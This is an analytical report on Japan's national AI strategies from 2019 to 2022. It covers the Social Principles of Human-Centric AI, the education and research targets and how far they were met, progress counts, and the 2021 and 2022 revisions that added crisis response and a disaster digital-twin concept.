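# Japan's national AI strategies, 2019–2022

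## What was AI Strategy 2019, and what principles did it rest on?

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) was the Japanese government's plan for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into schools, laboratories, industry and public services. The council, a group of cabinet ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary, adopted it on 11 June 2019. The plan took its values from the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (Social Principles), which the council had approved that March. The government reviewed the plan in 2020, reissued it with changes in 2021 and rewrote it in 2022.

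The council approved AI Strategy 2019 and a biotechnology strategy together in June, at a meeting that lasted sixteen minutes. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga presided, and nobody objected when the science and technology minister, Takuya Hirai, asked for objections to the drafts, according to the record the council published under its Japanese name (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議, 2019). Experts had already done much of the work. Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the government's panel of AI experts, had brought ministers a proposal for the strategy in March. According to the minutes of that meeting, he insisted that it was more than a collection of the ministries' existing projects (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議, 2019).

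### Why ministers wanted a new plan

The council opened the strategy by admitting that it was hard to argue Japan was competitive enough in AI. US and Chinese companies were fighting for supremacy in the use of big data, it wrote, and Japan had fallen behind. It added that "some" were more hopeful, because AI could be used in so many fields that the race to collect and use data on the ground had just begun, and "the decisive contest is yet to come".

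Both halves of this diagnosis come almost word for word from an action plan of August 2018, *人工知能技術戦略実行計画* (内閣府 [Cabinet Office], 2018), which is more specific. The plan lists research papers, business adoption, training, the linking of data and support for start-ups as areas where Japan trailed the US and China. It also identifies the data still open to competition, namely workplace data that the giant platform companies had not yet collected.

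That last point matters a great deal because, if the valuable data of the next decade came from hospitals, farms and factories, a country that had lost the contest over search engines and social networks could still do well. The assumption was reasonable but uncertain. The council gave no evidence for it in the 2019 text and did not name the people who held the view.

The other motive was that Japan had to deal with an ageing, shrinking population and decaying infrastructure before most other countries did. Ministers did not expect technology alone to solve these problems, and wrote that social institutions would have to change too. They called the result Society 5.0, a term from the government's 2016 science plan for the stage after the information society, or Society 4.0. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes it as a human-centred society that merges cyberspace and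 physical space closely enough to pursue economic growth and solve social problems at the same time. That means goods and services that fit people's needs whatever their region, age, sex or language.

Japan already had an AI strategy of a sort before 2019. In April 2016 the prime minister ordered a set of research goals and a roadmap for industry, and the government created the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, chaired by Anzai, to write them. The council was also to bring together five national research institutes under three ministries, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) slides *政策討議（ＡＩ戦略） 論点* (2018). Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy of March 2017 prioritized productivity, health and care, mobility and information security. According to the English summary in the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Japan AI Strategy*, the plan had three phases: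 first, more use of AI and data in service industries; then public use, with new industries growing up around it; and finally an "ecosystem" in which the separate fields connect and merge.

The August 2018 action plan set a goal and a date for each of these measures. But the 2017 strategy was mainly a plan for research centres and the industries that would use their results. The 2019 strategy was much broader, with education reforms from primary school upwards and chapters on digital government and ethics.

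### The Social Principles and the people who drafted them

Work on the Social Principles took about a year. A review council met through 2018, and Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* draws on the minutes of eight of its sessions. In February 2019 a successor with 25 members took over. Osamu Sudoh, an information scholar at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratory, was vice-chair. The members came mostly from universities, research institutes and large companies such as Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data. Exceptions included a doctor from the Japan Medical Association and a specialist in technology for the elderly. The list of affiliations includes no trade union or consumer organisation.

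At the March meeting, the communications minister, Masatoshi Ishida, said the text drew partly on his ministry's earlier principles for AI development. The only objection on record was a minor one from Toshimitsu Motegi, the minister for economic revitalisation, who thought the Japanese title should describe people as the agents in an AI society, not just its centre. Hirai replied, after the council had approved the text, that the drafters had been thinking of the English word "human-centric".

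The Social Principles begin with three values. The first is dignity, which the document explains partly by ruling out a society that relies too heavily on AI or uses it to control people's behaviour for the sake of efficiency. The second is diversity and inclusion, which means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. The third is sustainability, which covers new businesses, narrower social gaps and action on climate change.

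Seven principles follow:

1. Human-centric: the use of AI must not infringe constitutional or international human rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have an equal chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, while policymakers and managers need an accurate understanding of the technology.
3. Privacy: AI that uses personal data must not harm anyone's freedom, dignity or equality, and people should have a real part in managing their own data.
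4. Security: society should weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, pay for research on those risks and avoid depending on one or a few types of AI.
5. Fair competition: a country or company with a dominant share of AI resources must not use that position to gather data unfairly, infringe sovereignty or compete unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI must not discriminate without justification, and people should get an explanation, suited to the case, of when AI is in use, where its data come from and what makes its results reliable.
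7. Innovation: government, universities and firms should work together across borders, develop ways to test the quality of AI and share data and computing power, and government should remove rules that stand in the way.

The fifth principle is the most unusual for an ethics text. It names no country, though ten weeks later ministers wrote about American and Chinese companies fighting for supremacy.

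All seven principles address society at large, especially legislators and officials. The drafters planned a second set of principles for developers and operators but wrote only a few lines about it. Companies were to write their own rules in keeping with the text, and the drafters hoped for a quick international consensus in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". A guideline from the Cabinet Office (2026) still builds on the Social Principles.

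### What an AI-ready society asks of people

The principles are meant for an "AI-ready society", one that has changed enough to benefit fully from AI, or that can adopt it promptly when needed. The Cabinet Office text sets fairly demanding requirements for such a society.

Individuals should learn enough about AI to use it at work and in daily life. They should also know that data can mislead through statistical bias, bias that reflects social conditions, or bias that someone introduces on purpose. Firms should build their strategies on the assumption that they will use AI, and should offer more flexible working.

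Institutions have the most requirements to meet. Health care, finance, insurance, transport and energy all need systems that can exchange data. All information should be in a digital form that AI can analyse. Government, industry, universities and the public need a standing arrangement for judging AI's effects and revising the rules, and it should include people whose views are rarely heard. According to the document, machines may take over complex processes, but humans still have to answer the question "What are we using AI for?"

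Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, was using the same idea. Its *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019), subtitled "For an AI-Ready Society", came out on 19 February, more than five weeks before ministers approved the Social Principles. The strategy divided the work between companies, individuals, and social systems and industrial platforms. It set out a five-level scale for companies, covering managers, specialists, ordinary employees, and systems and data. It grouped individuals into researchers, engineers and users, each with their own training needs.

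The federation emphasized winning more openly than the Social Principles did. It argued that the main area of competition was shifting to the real world, where Japanese firms could use their experience in handling data on site and running integrated systems. It wanted companies to treat ethics rules and data policies as "a competitive strength, not a cost". It also called for "trusted quality AI", a phrase the government then used as a research heading in AI Strategy 2019.

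It is hard to tell who borrowed from whom. Kitano chaired Keidanren's task force on AI principles while he was vice-chair of the government's drafting council, and he also helped Anzai write the experts' proposal for the strategy, so ideas could easily have passed in both directions. Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023) replaced the slogan "AI-ready" with "AI-powered".

### Four objectives and a loose definition

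To turn the values into policy, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council set four strategic objectives. (It added another, Objective 0, on pandemics and disasters, in 2021.)

Objective 1 was for Japan to have the world's best base of people for the AI era, in proportion to its population, and to attract talent from abroad. The council had several groups in mind, from leading researchers to staff who could get AI working in a small business, and this led to yearly training targets.

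Objective 2, industrial competitiveness, turned the bet on workplace data into policy. Japan was to become a frontrunner in applying AI to "real world industry", meaning medicine, agriculture, materials, logistics, manufacturing equipment and other fields that create value only through contact with people, nature or hardware. The council left services that exist almost entirely online, such as e-commerce and social networks, as "a subject for future study". The big platform companies were strongest in these markets. Leaving them aside made sense if Japan had little chance there, but it also meant that the strategy included no plan for competing with the firms whose lead had prompted it.

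Under Objective 3, Japan was to develop technology, and the institutions to run it, for a "sustainable society that incorporates diversity", in which women, foreigners, elderly people and others could take a full part. Objective 4 was to lead international networks for research, education and social infrastructure in AI. Besides North America and Europe, the council wanted closer ties with Southeast Asia, India, the Middle East and Africa.

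The strategy divided work between companies and the state in a conventional way. Private companies would take the lead in industry, while the state would train people, pay for basic research, provide shared infrastructure, remove legal obstacles and work on ethics and governance. In return, the council expected companies to comply with the Social Principles, work with partners abroad and offer skilled people internationally competitive pay. Pay mattered because the government could train specialists and still lose them to better-paying employers overseas.

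The council defined AI broadly, as any system that realises "an intelligent function". It refused to tie the definition to machine learning, though it noted that most recent AI used it. It reasoned that people broadly agree on what AI is, that stricter definitions run into the vagueness of the word "intelligent", and that this vagueness may even have helped research. The Social Principles go further and treat AI as "highly complex information systems in general". These broad definitions kept both texts from dating quickly and let the strategy cover sensors, robots and communication networks, which makes it difficult to separate AI policy from general digital policy.

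### The productivity example

None of the four objectives contains a number. The closest they come is an illustration under Objective 2 of how much change the council had in mind. In 2017, Japan produced $47.5 per hour worked, compared with $72.0 in the US, $69.8 in Germany and $67.8 in France, adjusted for differences in price levels. The council wrote that to match such countries within about ten years, Japan would need nominal labour productivity to grow by more than 6% a year, which would take "a very bold change in industrial structure".

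The council did not explain how it calculated the figure, which looks too high at first. If US output per hour had stayed at $72.0, Japan would have needed to multiply its own by 72.0 ÷ 47.5, or about 1.52, over ten years. The tenth root of 1.52 is about 1.042, so growth of about 4.2% a year would have been enough.

The productivity target moves with the productivity of the US, Germany and France. The Japanese original, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), sets the target against those countries' productivity "of that time" (その時点の), meaning their level ten years on. The English translation leaves out "of that time". The 2021 edition, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021), repeats the Japanese sentence unchanged.

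Ten years of growth at 6% a year would take Japan from $47.5 to about $85 an hour. The last column shows how fast each of the other countries would have to grow to reach $85 at the same time.

| Country | Output per hour, 2017 | Japanese growth needed if the country stood still | Growth that would take the country to $85 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | $72.0 | 4.2% a year | 1.7% a year |
| Germany | $69.8 | 3.9% a year | 2.0% a year |
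| France | $67.8 | 3.6% a year | 2.3% a year |

The Japanese text gives the required rate as "a little over" 6% (６％強), so the council may have assumed growth abroad slightly above 1.7%. Even so, 1.7% is low for the US, because nominal growth includes price rises as well as extra output, and the US central bank's inflation target alone is 2%. If American output per hour had grown by 3% a year in nominal terms, Japan would have needed about 7.4% to catch up. The 6% figure was therefore probably an underestimate of the growth Japan needed to reach parity with the US.

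## What did the strategy promise in education and research, and what was delivered?

The four objectives of AI Strategy 2019 have no numerical targets, but its education chapter has one for almost every group from high school upwards, with a 2025 deadline. The council compared maths, data science and AI to "reading, writing, abacus", the old Japanese phrase for the basics every child learns.

Japan provided enough places on certified courses to meet its targets for university students. The result looks weaker when counting only students who finish those courses, and students report only slightly more skill than before. In research, commercial AI achieved some of the council's goals years early, mostly in ways the council had not planned.

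### The targets and the arithmetic behind them

| Group | People a year | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| High-school graduates | about 1 million (all) | Basic literacy in maths, data science and AI |
| University and technical-college graduates | about 500,000 (all) | Introductory skills, as part of their course |
| Part of the same group | about 250,000 | Ability to apply AI in their own field |
| Experts | about 2,000, including 100 of top class | Ability to create new things with AI |
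| Workers | about 1 million | Basic knowledge and practical skills |

Only the target for workers came with a full calculation. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council started from a workforce of about 60 million and wanted a quarter of it, 15 million people, to learn the basics over ten years. About 5 million of them would be new graduates, at 500,000 a year. That left 10 million existing workers to retrain, or 1 million a year. The council did not say why it chose a quarter. It also assumed that every new graduate would have learned the basics, so if the universities fall short, the retraining target is too low.

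For the target of 250,000 people with applied skills, the council counted about 160,000 students a year in science, engineering, agriculture, medicine and dentistry, then added 30% of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences. The total is about 270,000, and the council may have preferred 250,000 because it is half of 500,000. 今川 (2026), an official at the education ministry (MEXT), described the group in *大学等における数理・データサイエンス・AI教育の推進について* as half of all university and technical-college students, plus some high-school pupils.

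The expert targets are much looser. The council based the target of 2,000 experts a year on the number of Japanese companies with capital of at least ¥1 billion (about 6,000), and the target of 100 top-class experts on the number of industries (about 500). It gave no reason for choosing one expert a year for every three large companies, or one top-class expert for every five industries. The number of companies is also a poor guide to demand, because one car maker might need hundreds of experts and a holding company none.

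The council also wanted about 1 million people a year to learn to use AI on regional problems. It gave no basis for this figure and did not explain how far the group overlapped with the workers in the table.

### Information I and a device for every pupil

The main change in high schools was a compulsory subject called Information I, which began in FY2022. Pupils learn programming and the basics of networks, security and databases, and use them to find and solve problems. The first pupils required to take it graduated in March 2025, so by the council's deadline new graduates had taken the subject, though they had not necessarily learned it.

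Pupils tend to study what universities test, so the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議) wanted the high-school subject Information I in the national entrance exam. In 2019 it asked the education ministry (MEXT) to consider adding the subject from FY2024 as a computer-based test. In the strategy's 2021 edition, the council gave the ministry until the end of FY2021 to decide on the subject and left computer-based testing for later. Information I first appeared in the exam in January 2025. The council also hoped that many more universities would test the subject in their own admissions, for arts as well as science degrees, and planned to steer subsidies towards private universities that did.

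The council wanted at least one person with strong computing skills in every high school by FY2024, and one for every four primary and junior high schools by FY2022. It was prepared to use teacher-licensing rules flexibly to bring in engineers, data scientists and doctoral students. In 2021 it called for urgent action to find suitable high-school teachers, but did not say how large the shortage was. MEXT tracks the share of teachers who use digital tools in class, which was 75.3% in indicators from 2024, against a target of 100% for FY2025. This is weak evidence on the supply of qualified teachers, since a teacher can use tablets in a history lesson without being able to teach programming.

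The most visible change for younger children was the GIGA School programme, which aimed to give every pupil in compulsory education a computer or tablet. The 2019 strategy had asked only for goals and a roadmap, with one device per pupil as the eventual aim. 内閣府's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021) records that the government then brought the programme forward, and that by June 2021 the supply of devices to primary and junior high schools was going almost to plan. A separate subsidy had put educational software or services into 4,303 schools. Ministers had still not decided who would pay to replace worn-out devices. The options included local governments and parents, with help for poorer families.

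Supplying devices was easier than changing lessons. In the same MEXT indicators, pupils used their devices to interact with each other at least three times a week in 40.2% of primary schools and 34.1% of junior high schools, against a target of 80% by FY2026. This measure is narrow because it excludes individual work, such as practising arithmetic alone on a tablet every day.

For primary and junior high schools, the council wanted Japan to stay near the top of the world in maths and science and children to become more interested in both, but it set no headcount target. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), Japan ranked first among OECD countries in both subjects in PISA 2022, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. In TIMSS 2023, another international comparison, it came between third and sixth depending on the subject and age group. Japan was already near the top in 2019, so these results are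 weak evidence of the strategy's effect.

In the 2024 national tests, many primary pupils struggled to read the right values off a line graph and describe what they showed, the science journalist 小岩井忠道 reported in *データサイエンスの遅れ大学も* (2025). Junior high pupils had trouble comparing the distributions of several groups and explaining their conclusions. These skills are close to what the council meant by the foundations of data science.

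### University courses: places, students and skills

MEXT promotes the university targets mainly by certifying programmes. A university, junior college or technical college submits a programme that counts towards graduation, normally one it has already run, and an expert panel reviews it. Initial certification lasts five years. The literacy level opened in FY2021 and the applied level in FY2022. A consortium based mainly at 11 universities writes model curricula and teaching materials for the other institutions.

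The 2025 figures below come from 経済産業省's *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度* (2025) and the 2026 figures from MEXT.

| Level | Target for FY2025 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 500,000 a year | about 550,000 places, 592 programmes | about 610,000 places, 655 programmes |
| Applied | 250,000 a year | about 250,000 places, 366 programmes | about 290,000 places, 421 programmes |

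Japan had enough places at both levels in the target year. But the number of places is the number of students in each year group who could take the programme, whether or not they do.

The literacy target was also too low to cover "all" students. By 今川's figures, Japan had about 1.06 million 18-year-olds in 2024, and a number equal to about 63% of that, or roughly 670,000, went on to universities, junior colleges and technical colleges. Even the 610,000 places of 2026 would not be enough for everyone. In August 2025, 51.4% of institutions were certified at the literacy level and 21.7% at the applied level. The institutions certified at the literacy level accounted for most of the places needed, so the others must be small on average.

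The programmes can be short. Of the 46 that MEXT certified for the first time at the literacy level in August 2026, 30 require two credits or fewer, while a Japanese bachelor's degree requires at least 124. At the applied level, the newly certified programmes range from 2 to 32 credits, so the amount of teaching students receive may differ greatly between universities.

Individual universities publish figures for enrolment and completion, and these differ enormously:

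- Okayama University admits 2,222 students a year. In FY2024, 2,278 students took its literacy programme and 2,261 completed it.
- 大阪大学 (Osaka University) had 7,988 students taking literacy-level courses in FY2025 and 461 completing the programme. Two years earlier, 3,372 had taken the courses and 806 had completed it.
- The University of Fukui had 408 completions in FY2024 among 3,435 eligible students, according to 福井大学's *2024年度「数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム」自己点検・評価結果* (2025).

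Some of the 94% of Osaka students who had not completed the programme may have taken a single course out of interest, and others may finish in a later year, so the figure is not a failure rate. The Fukui total covers several year groups, so 408 completions could be close to half of one year's intake. Low enrolment was a bigger obstacle there than failure. Most eligible students had not signed up that year, and 86% of those who registered for the introductory data science course passed it. Fukui's applied programme in engineering had 2,373 eligible students and no completions.

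Data from three universities cannot establish a national completion rate, but they show why the number of places is a poor substitute for one. At Okayama, nearly as many students complete the training as there are places. At Osaka, enrolment more than doubled in two years while completions fell by over 40%.

It is harder to establish what students learn. MEXT and a national research institute surveyed university students in the winter of 2024–25, and 53% said they had gained knowledge and skills in maths, statistics and data science at least to some extent, up from 51% two years earlier. By comparison, 89% said this of their own specialist subject, and only foreign languages scored lower than data science. The survey is limited evidence because only about 130,000 of roughly a million students replied, the question did not mention AI, and students may misjudge their own ability. Still, a rise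 of two points is small for a period when MEXT was certifying programmes across the country.

A shortage of lecturers may be part of the reason. The number of universities with a data science faculty or department rose from 4 in FY2020 to 40 in FY2025, according to 統計エキスパート人材育成コンソーシアム's *AI時代を支える 新たな統計エキスパート人材育成* (2026). The consortium, which trains university statistics teachers, describes a marked shortage of specialists and doubts that the current rate of supply can keep up with AI. Its new training project runs until FY2030.

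In April 2022, ministers wrote in the Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* that the goals for schools and company training "are being achieved", though they conceded that the effects had not fully appeared. At the time, MEXT had not certified any applied-level programmes.

### Workers and experts

There is much less evidence on the targets of 1 million workers and 2,000 experts a year. The progress report of June 2021 gives no total for either. It mentions 732 participants, some of them abroad, in AI Quest, an online programme where people practise solving business problems with AI. The council also planned to trial AI courses for national civil servants in FY2021, and then to consider training all of them within three years.

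Demand was probably far larger than the expert target. A March 2019 study for the economy ministry (METI) estimated that Japan could be short of 545,000 advanced IT workers in 2030 if few people retrained, although this category was broader than the council's "experts".

Japan's international rankings have not improved either. 今川 cites the business school IMD, which ranked Japan 23rd for digital competitiveness in 2019 and 30th in 2025. For digital and technical skills, it ranked 65th out of 69. The first students to benefit from the university reforms make up a tiny part of the workforce, so it would be unfair to blame those reforms for the rankings. Only the retraining target could have made a difference by 2025.

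### Three research centres and a network

The council thought that Japanese AI research was noticeably behind in fundamental areas and that the country could no longer cover the whole field alone. Basic and applied research had developed separately, with little movement between them. The council decided to give three national centres distinct roles and build a network around them.

- The Center for Advanced Intelligence Project at the research institute RIKEN (RIKEN AIP) works mainly on theory and new basic methods. In April 2021 it had 44 teams or units, with 337 researchers and other staff and 289 visiting researchers, according to MEXT.
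- The Artificial Intelligence Research Center at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST AIRC) helps companies put research to use. AIST also runs ABCI, a large computing facility for AI.
- The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) works on language, translation, speech and models of the brain.

The AI R&D Network linked these centres to universities and other institutes, and AIST was to run its office. Members were to share results, set up joint projects and support young researchers. The network had 115 members by March 2021, but that figure does not measure how much research they did together.

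The council divided the research into four programmes. The first, AI Core, covered theory, computer chips and Trusted Quality AI. The second dealt with AI for real-world industry, where data are often scarce, inaccurate or incomplete. Another, on "inclusion technology", was for people with different needs, although the council admitted that this was not yet a well-established concept.

The last programme, on "emergent" research, did not restrict topics. The council reasoned that many disruptive innovations come from areas that nobody has made a priority. This is a sensible hedge in a plan with so many fixed goals. To attract researchers from abroad, the council also wanted to use English for recruiting and managing the programmes, and to invite about 100 leading AI researchers to Japan each year.

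By mid-2021, the Cabinet Office could list some results. Researchers had proved mathematically that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, can find the best overall solution to a problem and predict well from data with very many variables. Another team had used ideas from quantum physics to predict the properties of unknown compounds much more accurately. Machine translation of single short sentences had become accurate enough for practical use, and private companies were selling services based on it. Government officials also used the technology, drafting the English version of AI Strategy 2022 with TexTra, NICT's translation system.

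### The 2019 timetable against AI in 2026

An appendix to the strategy lists dozens of research goals, with dates from FY2019 to FY2050. Many of the hardware goals are measurable, such as AI chips with at least ten times better power performance by FY2022. The language goals are vaguer. The council wanted translation to advance from everyday conversation in FY2020 to discussion in FY2025 and "severe negotiations" in FY2030, but set no error rate for any stage.

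The strategy promised practical simultaneous interpretation by FY2025, across many languages and subjects, with high accuracy and as little delay as possible. In 2021 the government set a goal of having it in use at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Live interpretation is now a common feature of phones, earphones and meeting software, so the forecast was about right. Whether the quality is "practical" depends on the use, since tourists can tolerate more mistakes than diplomats.

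The council expected that by FY2030 spoken dialogue systems would be able to give people new ideas through brainstorming or casual chat. Commercial chatbots could do this several years earlier. The council also expected that by FY2035 speech recognition would cope with everyday conversation by drawing on context and knowledge of the world, and current systems already do most of this.

The "AI scientist" goal is harder to judge. By FY2030, the system was to form hypotheses, design experiments, run them automatically and check the results, all at the level of cells. AI systems in 2026 can already do the computational parts, often very well, and automated laboratories can run some of the experiments. The physical work is harder to speed up because cells take days to grow. With more than three years left, the goal looks within reach.

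The dates for language were very inaccurate because the council had listed translation, dialogue, question answering and speech as separate projects, each with its own methods and deadline. Companies instead trained large general models on huge amounts of text and other data, and a single model could then do most of these tasks. The council noticed the change fairly early. In the 2021 edition, it named BERT and GPT, two early families of such models, as examples of a major breakthrough.

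Some of the goals under Trusted Quality AI instead fell behind schedule. The council hoped researchers could explain the basis of deep learning's judgements by FY2025, but they still cannot do so fully. Its most distant goals, which came from brain research, were algorithms that imitate how the brain processes information by FY2040 and a computer architecture that does so at practical speed by FY2050. Large language models advanced faster than the timetable without either of these.

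## How did the revisions of 2020, 2021 and 2022 change the strategy?

COVID-19 reached Japan about seven months after ministers adopted AI Strategy 2019 and prompted the largest changes in the later revisions. The government made manufacturing a priority in 2020, added an objective on pandemics and disasters in 2021, and made that objective the leading one when it rewrote the strategy in 2022. It counted about nine in ten measures as on schedule but admitted that it could not yet fully feel their effects.

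### The first follow-up

The government planned regular follow-ups to count the measures on schedule and revise the list. The clearest change in the first, in June 2020, was to the priority fields for "social implementation", the strategy's term for putting research results to use in industry, public services and daily life. AI Strategy 2019 had five: health and care, agriculture, national resilience (infrastructure and disaster prevention), transport and logistics, and smart cities. The follow-up added manufacturing, according to the 2021 edition from the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議). The council wanted AI to preserve the know-how of skilled workers before they retired, and most of the early support went to small firms.

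The pandemic's effect on the 2020 list is harder to determine. In the 2021 edition, the council labelled each measure as new, updated or continued. Several continued measures mention COVID-19, so they probably date from the 2020 follow-up. One was to bring outside IT specialists into schools to keep remote lessons running, and another was to stop companies from cutting joint research with universities too sharply. These measures were modest additions to existing chapters.

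### Nine in ten measures on schedule

Officials sorted the measures due each fiscal year into those on schedule and those wholly or partly unfinished. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) gave these totals in June 2021:

| Field | On schedule, FY2019 | On schedule, FY2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Education reform | 27 of 31 (87%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Research | 11 of 16 (69%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| Social implementation | 24 of 26 (92%) | 43 of 44 (98%) |
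| Data infrastructure | 8 of 9 (89%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Digital government and small firms | 3 of 3 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Ethics and other | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Total | 77 of 89 (87%) | 154 of 171 (90%) |

The group of measures on digital government and small firms had the worst score in FY2020, the year when the pandemic made digital government most urgent. But the group had only ten measures, so its score would have risen to 80% if two more had been on time.

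The bigger problem is that officials were counting actions that varied enormously in size. On the 2021 list, considering who should pay to replace pupils' tablets is one measure, and operating the Fugaku supercomputer is another. A trial that starts on time also counts as on schedule, even if no hospital ever uses the technology. Social implementation as a whole scored 98%, yet the council wrote that many of the health measures were still under study or in trials.

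Some areas showed better signs of actual use. Cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves in limited conditions while a human stays ready to take over, had gone on sale after the government finished the necessary rules. The transport ministry had put data on about 220,000 bridges, tunnels, dams and ground surveys on one searchable platform. In farming, however, trials of "smart agriculture" covered 148 districts in FY2020, while the target was for nearly all main farmers to use data by 2025.

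The council also reported that 35% of the bodies managing infrastructure under the transport ministry had adopted new inspection technology, which was ahead of plan. The figure is from March 2019, three months before the strategy existed, so the strategy could not have caused this adoption.

Ministers acknowledged in 2021 that they could not yet fully feel the strategy's effects in any of the main areas, including skills, industrial competitiveness and research. In its English overview, published in August 2022, the Government of Japan said more mildly that "the benefits of some measures have not yet been widely recognized".

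### AI Strategy 2021 and Objective 0

AI Strategy 2021 was subtitled as another follow-up, and most of it repeats the 2019 text with an updated list of measures. The main addition is Strategic Objective 0, under which Japan was to build the organisation and technology to protect life and property as far as possible in pandemics and large disasters, and then keep that organisation and technology running properly.

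The council argued that COVID-19 would not be the last pandemic. It also expected frequent emergencies of other kinds, including stronger typhoons, an earthquake directly beneath Tokyo and another along the Nankai Trough, the fault zone off Japan's Pacific coast.

In an unusually blunt explanation of the objective, the council wrote that COVID-19 had exposed an "unbelievable" delay in digitisation, in companies as well as government. Organisations were passing information to each other on paper, it was often unclear who owned which data, and the rules for linking and accessing data in an emergency were inadequate. The council described these as problems that came before any AI strategy. It was right, since a model cannot forecast hospital demand from records that exist only on paper, but the admission was awkward because the plan was supposed to make Japan a world leader in applying AI.

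In 2021 the council planned little new work under the new objective. It would do what it could through existing programmes in the first year and only "consider" new ones from FY2022. The more important reforms came through six digital reform laws that parliament passed in May 2021. These led to a Digital Agency that September, a shared government cloud and common IT systems for local governments.

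The council also paid more attention to language models than it had in 2019. It called BERT and GPT a breakthrough and noted that GPT-3 could write text that seemed human. It expected transformers, the type of neural network these models use, to spread to images and video, and wanted AIST, one of the three national research centres, to build on them.

Ministers approved the 2021 edition on 11 June, in a twenty-minute meeting with four other items on the agenda. According to the minutes from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), nobody objected. The science minister, Shinji Inoue, said a new strategy was needed partly because of the technological rivalry between the US and China. Chief Cabinet Secretary Katsunobu Kato, who presided, also mentioned security and ethics, and asked for the new strategy by the end of the year. It came out in April 2022, about four months late.

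### Crises come first in 2022

A five-person study group prepared AI Strategy 2022. Its chair, Hiroaki Kitano, had helped write both the Social Principles and the experts' proposal for the 2019 strategy. The other members were an energy company executive, a cybersecurity researcher, a futurist, and a Keio University professor who was also chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan.

The text sent to ministers, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), has four parts: the basics, imminent crises, social implementation, and the continuing work on education, research, data, digital government, small firms and ethics. The education targets stayed the same.

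The name of Objective 0 also became more urgent. In January 2022, 内閣府's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022) called it "dealing with the non-everyday" (非日常への対処). By April, 内閣府's *ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022) called it "dealing with imminent crises" (差し迫った危機への対処).

The council divided the crisis work into three strands. "AI for National Resilience" covers disasters and the country's ability to recover from them, and "AI for Planetary Resilience" covers climate change, biodiversity, food and energy. "Resilient and Responsible AI" is meant to keep the systems used in the other two secure and trustworthy.

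The council's case for national resilience covered Japan's social and economic problems as well as earthquakes. It argued that a shrinking population, poor public finances and slow digitisation were weakening the country, which would make the next great disaster harder to survive. It therefore wanted plans for the recovery as well as the emergency.

It supported this by noting that great earthquakes struck in the 1850s, shortly before the fall of the shogunate, and again around the end of the Second World War, before Japan's years of rapid growth. Planning for recovery is sensible, but this history is a poor argument for it. American warships had forced the shogunate to open its ports before the earthquakes of December 1854, and defeat in the war did far more than any earthquake to shape postwar Japan.

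One of the two goals under national resilience was to build digital twins, which are computer models of real places or systems, updated with live data and used for simulation. The other was a "data economic zone" linking Japanese data platforms with foreign ones, such as India Stack, India's set of shared digital systems. The reasoning was that companies with customers, suppliers and development teams abroad could keep operating after a disaster at home, which may well be true of large firms. The zone was also an ordinary export policy with a new justification, and the council said openly that it wanted Objective 0 to create business opportunities.

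### One earthquake in eight simulations

A footnote gives the most detailed account of the digital twin. It lists eight simulations that should run together, update as a disaster unfolds and show officials what different responses would achieve. The footnote gives no example, but one might be a strong earthquake beneath Tokyo at six o'clock on a weekday evening, with heavy rain forecast overnight.

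1. **Weather and ground.** The twin estimates the shaking in each district and tracks the approaching rain.
2. **Damage to the land.** It predicts landslides and failed river defences. Here, it finds a cracked levee in the low-lying east of the city that may give way when the river rises.
3. **People.** Trains have stopped, and thousands of commuters are stuck around a station in the area that would flood.
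4. **Rescue.** The twin predicts where fire crews, police, the Self-Defense Forces and allied troops can go, and what will hold them up. A damaged bridge blocks the quickest route to the station.
5. **Infrastructure.** It follows damage and repairs to electricity, water, sewerage, roads and waste collection. A power cut has stopped the drainage pumps near the levee.
6. **Shelters.** Two of the nearest schools would flood, and the others are filling up.
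7. **Supplies.** The remaining shelters will run out of drinking water by morning, and the delivery lorries need the same bridge.
8. **Government.** The twin shows whether national and local bodies are working together. Two offices have each assumed that the other is arranging the bridge repair.

The benefit comes from linking these simulations. A flood forecast changes which shelters are usable, which changes where people go and how much water each shelter needs. Officials could compare repairing the bridge first with restoring power to the pumps first, and see how each choice affects commuters, shelters and deliveries, without having to combine the results of eight separate models by telephone.

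The digital twin would be extremely difficult to build. The council wanted predictions that combine the work of separate rescue and repair organisations, feedback between the simulations, and models that staff can alter quickly. The sensors, communications and power supply would have to survive the earthquake. Someone would also have to keep updating the number of people in each shelter through the night. If those numbers arrived on paper, the twin would be hours out of date.

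The projects that followed from this were much narrower. 内閣府's *ＡＩ戦略2022（案）概要* (2022) lists the main measures for national resilience by ministry:

- better collection and analysis of remote-sensing data;
- research on forecasting weather, earthquake shaking, floods and landslides;
- technology for designing digital systems that work together;
- the transport ministry's data platform, infrastructure databases and 3D city models;
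- an AI system for safer and more efficient shipping;
- a data system for the food supply chain, which would also support exports.

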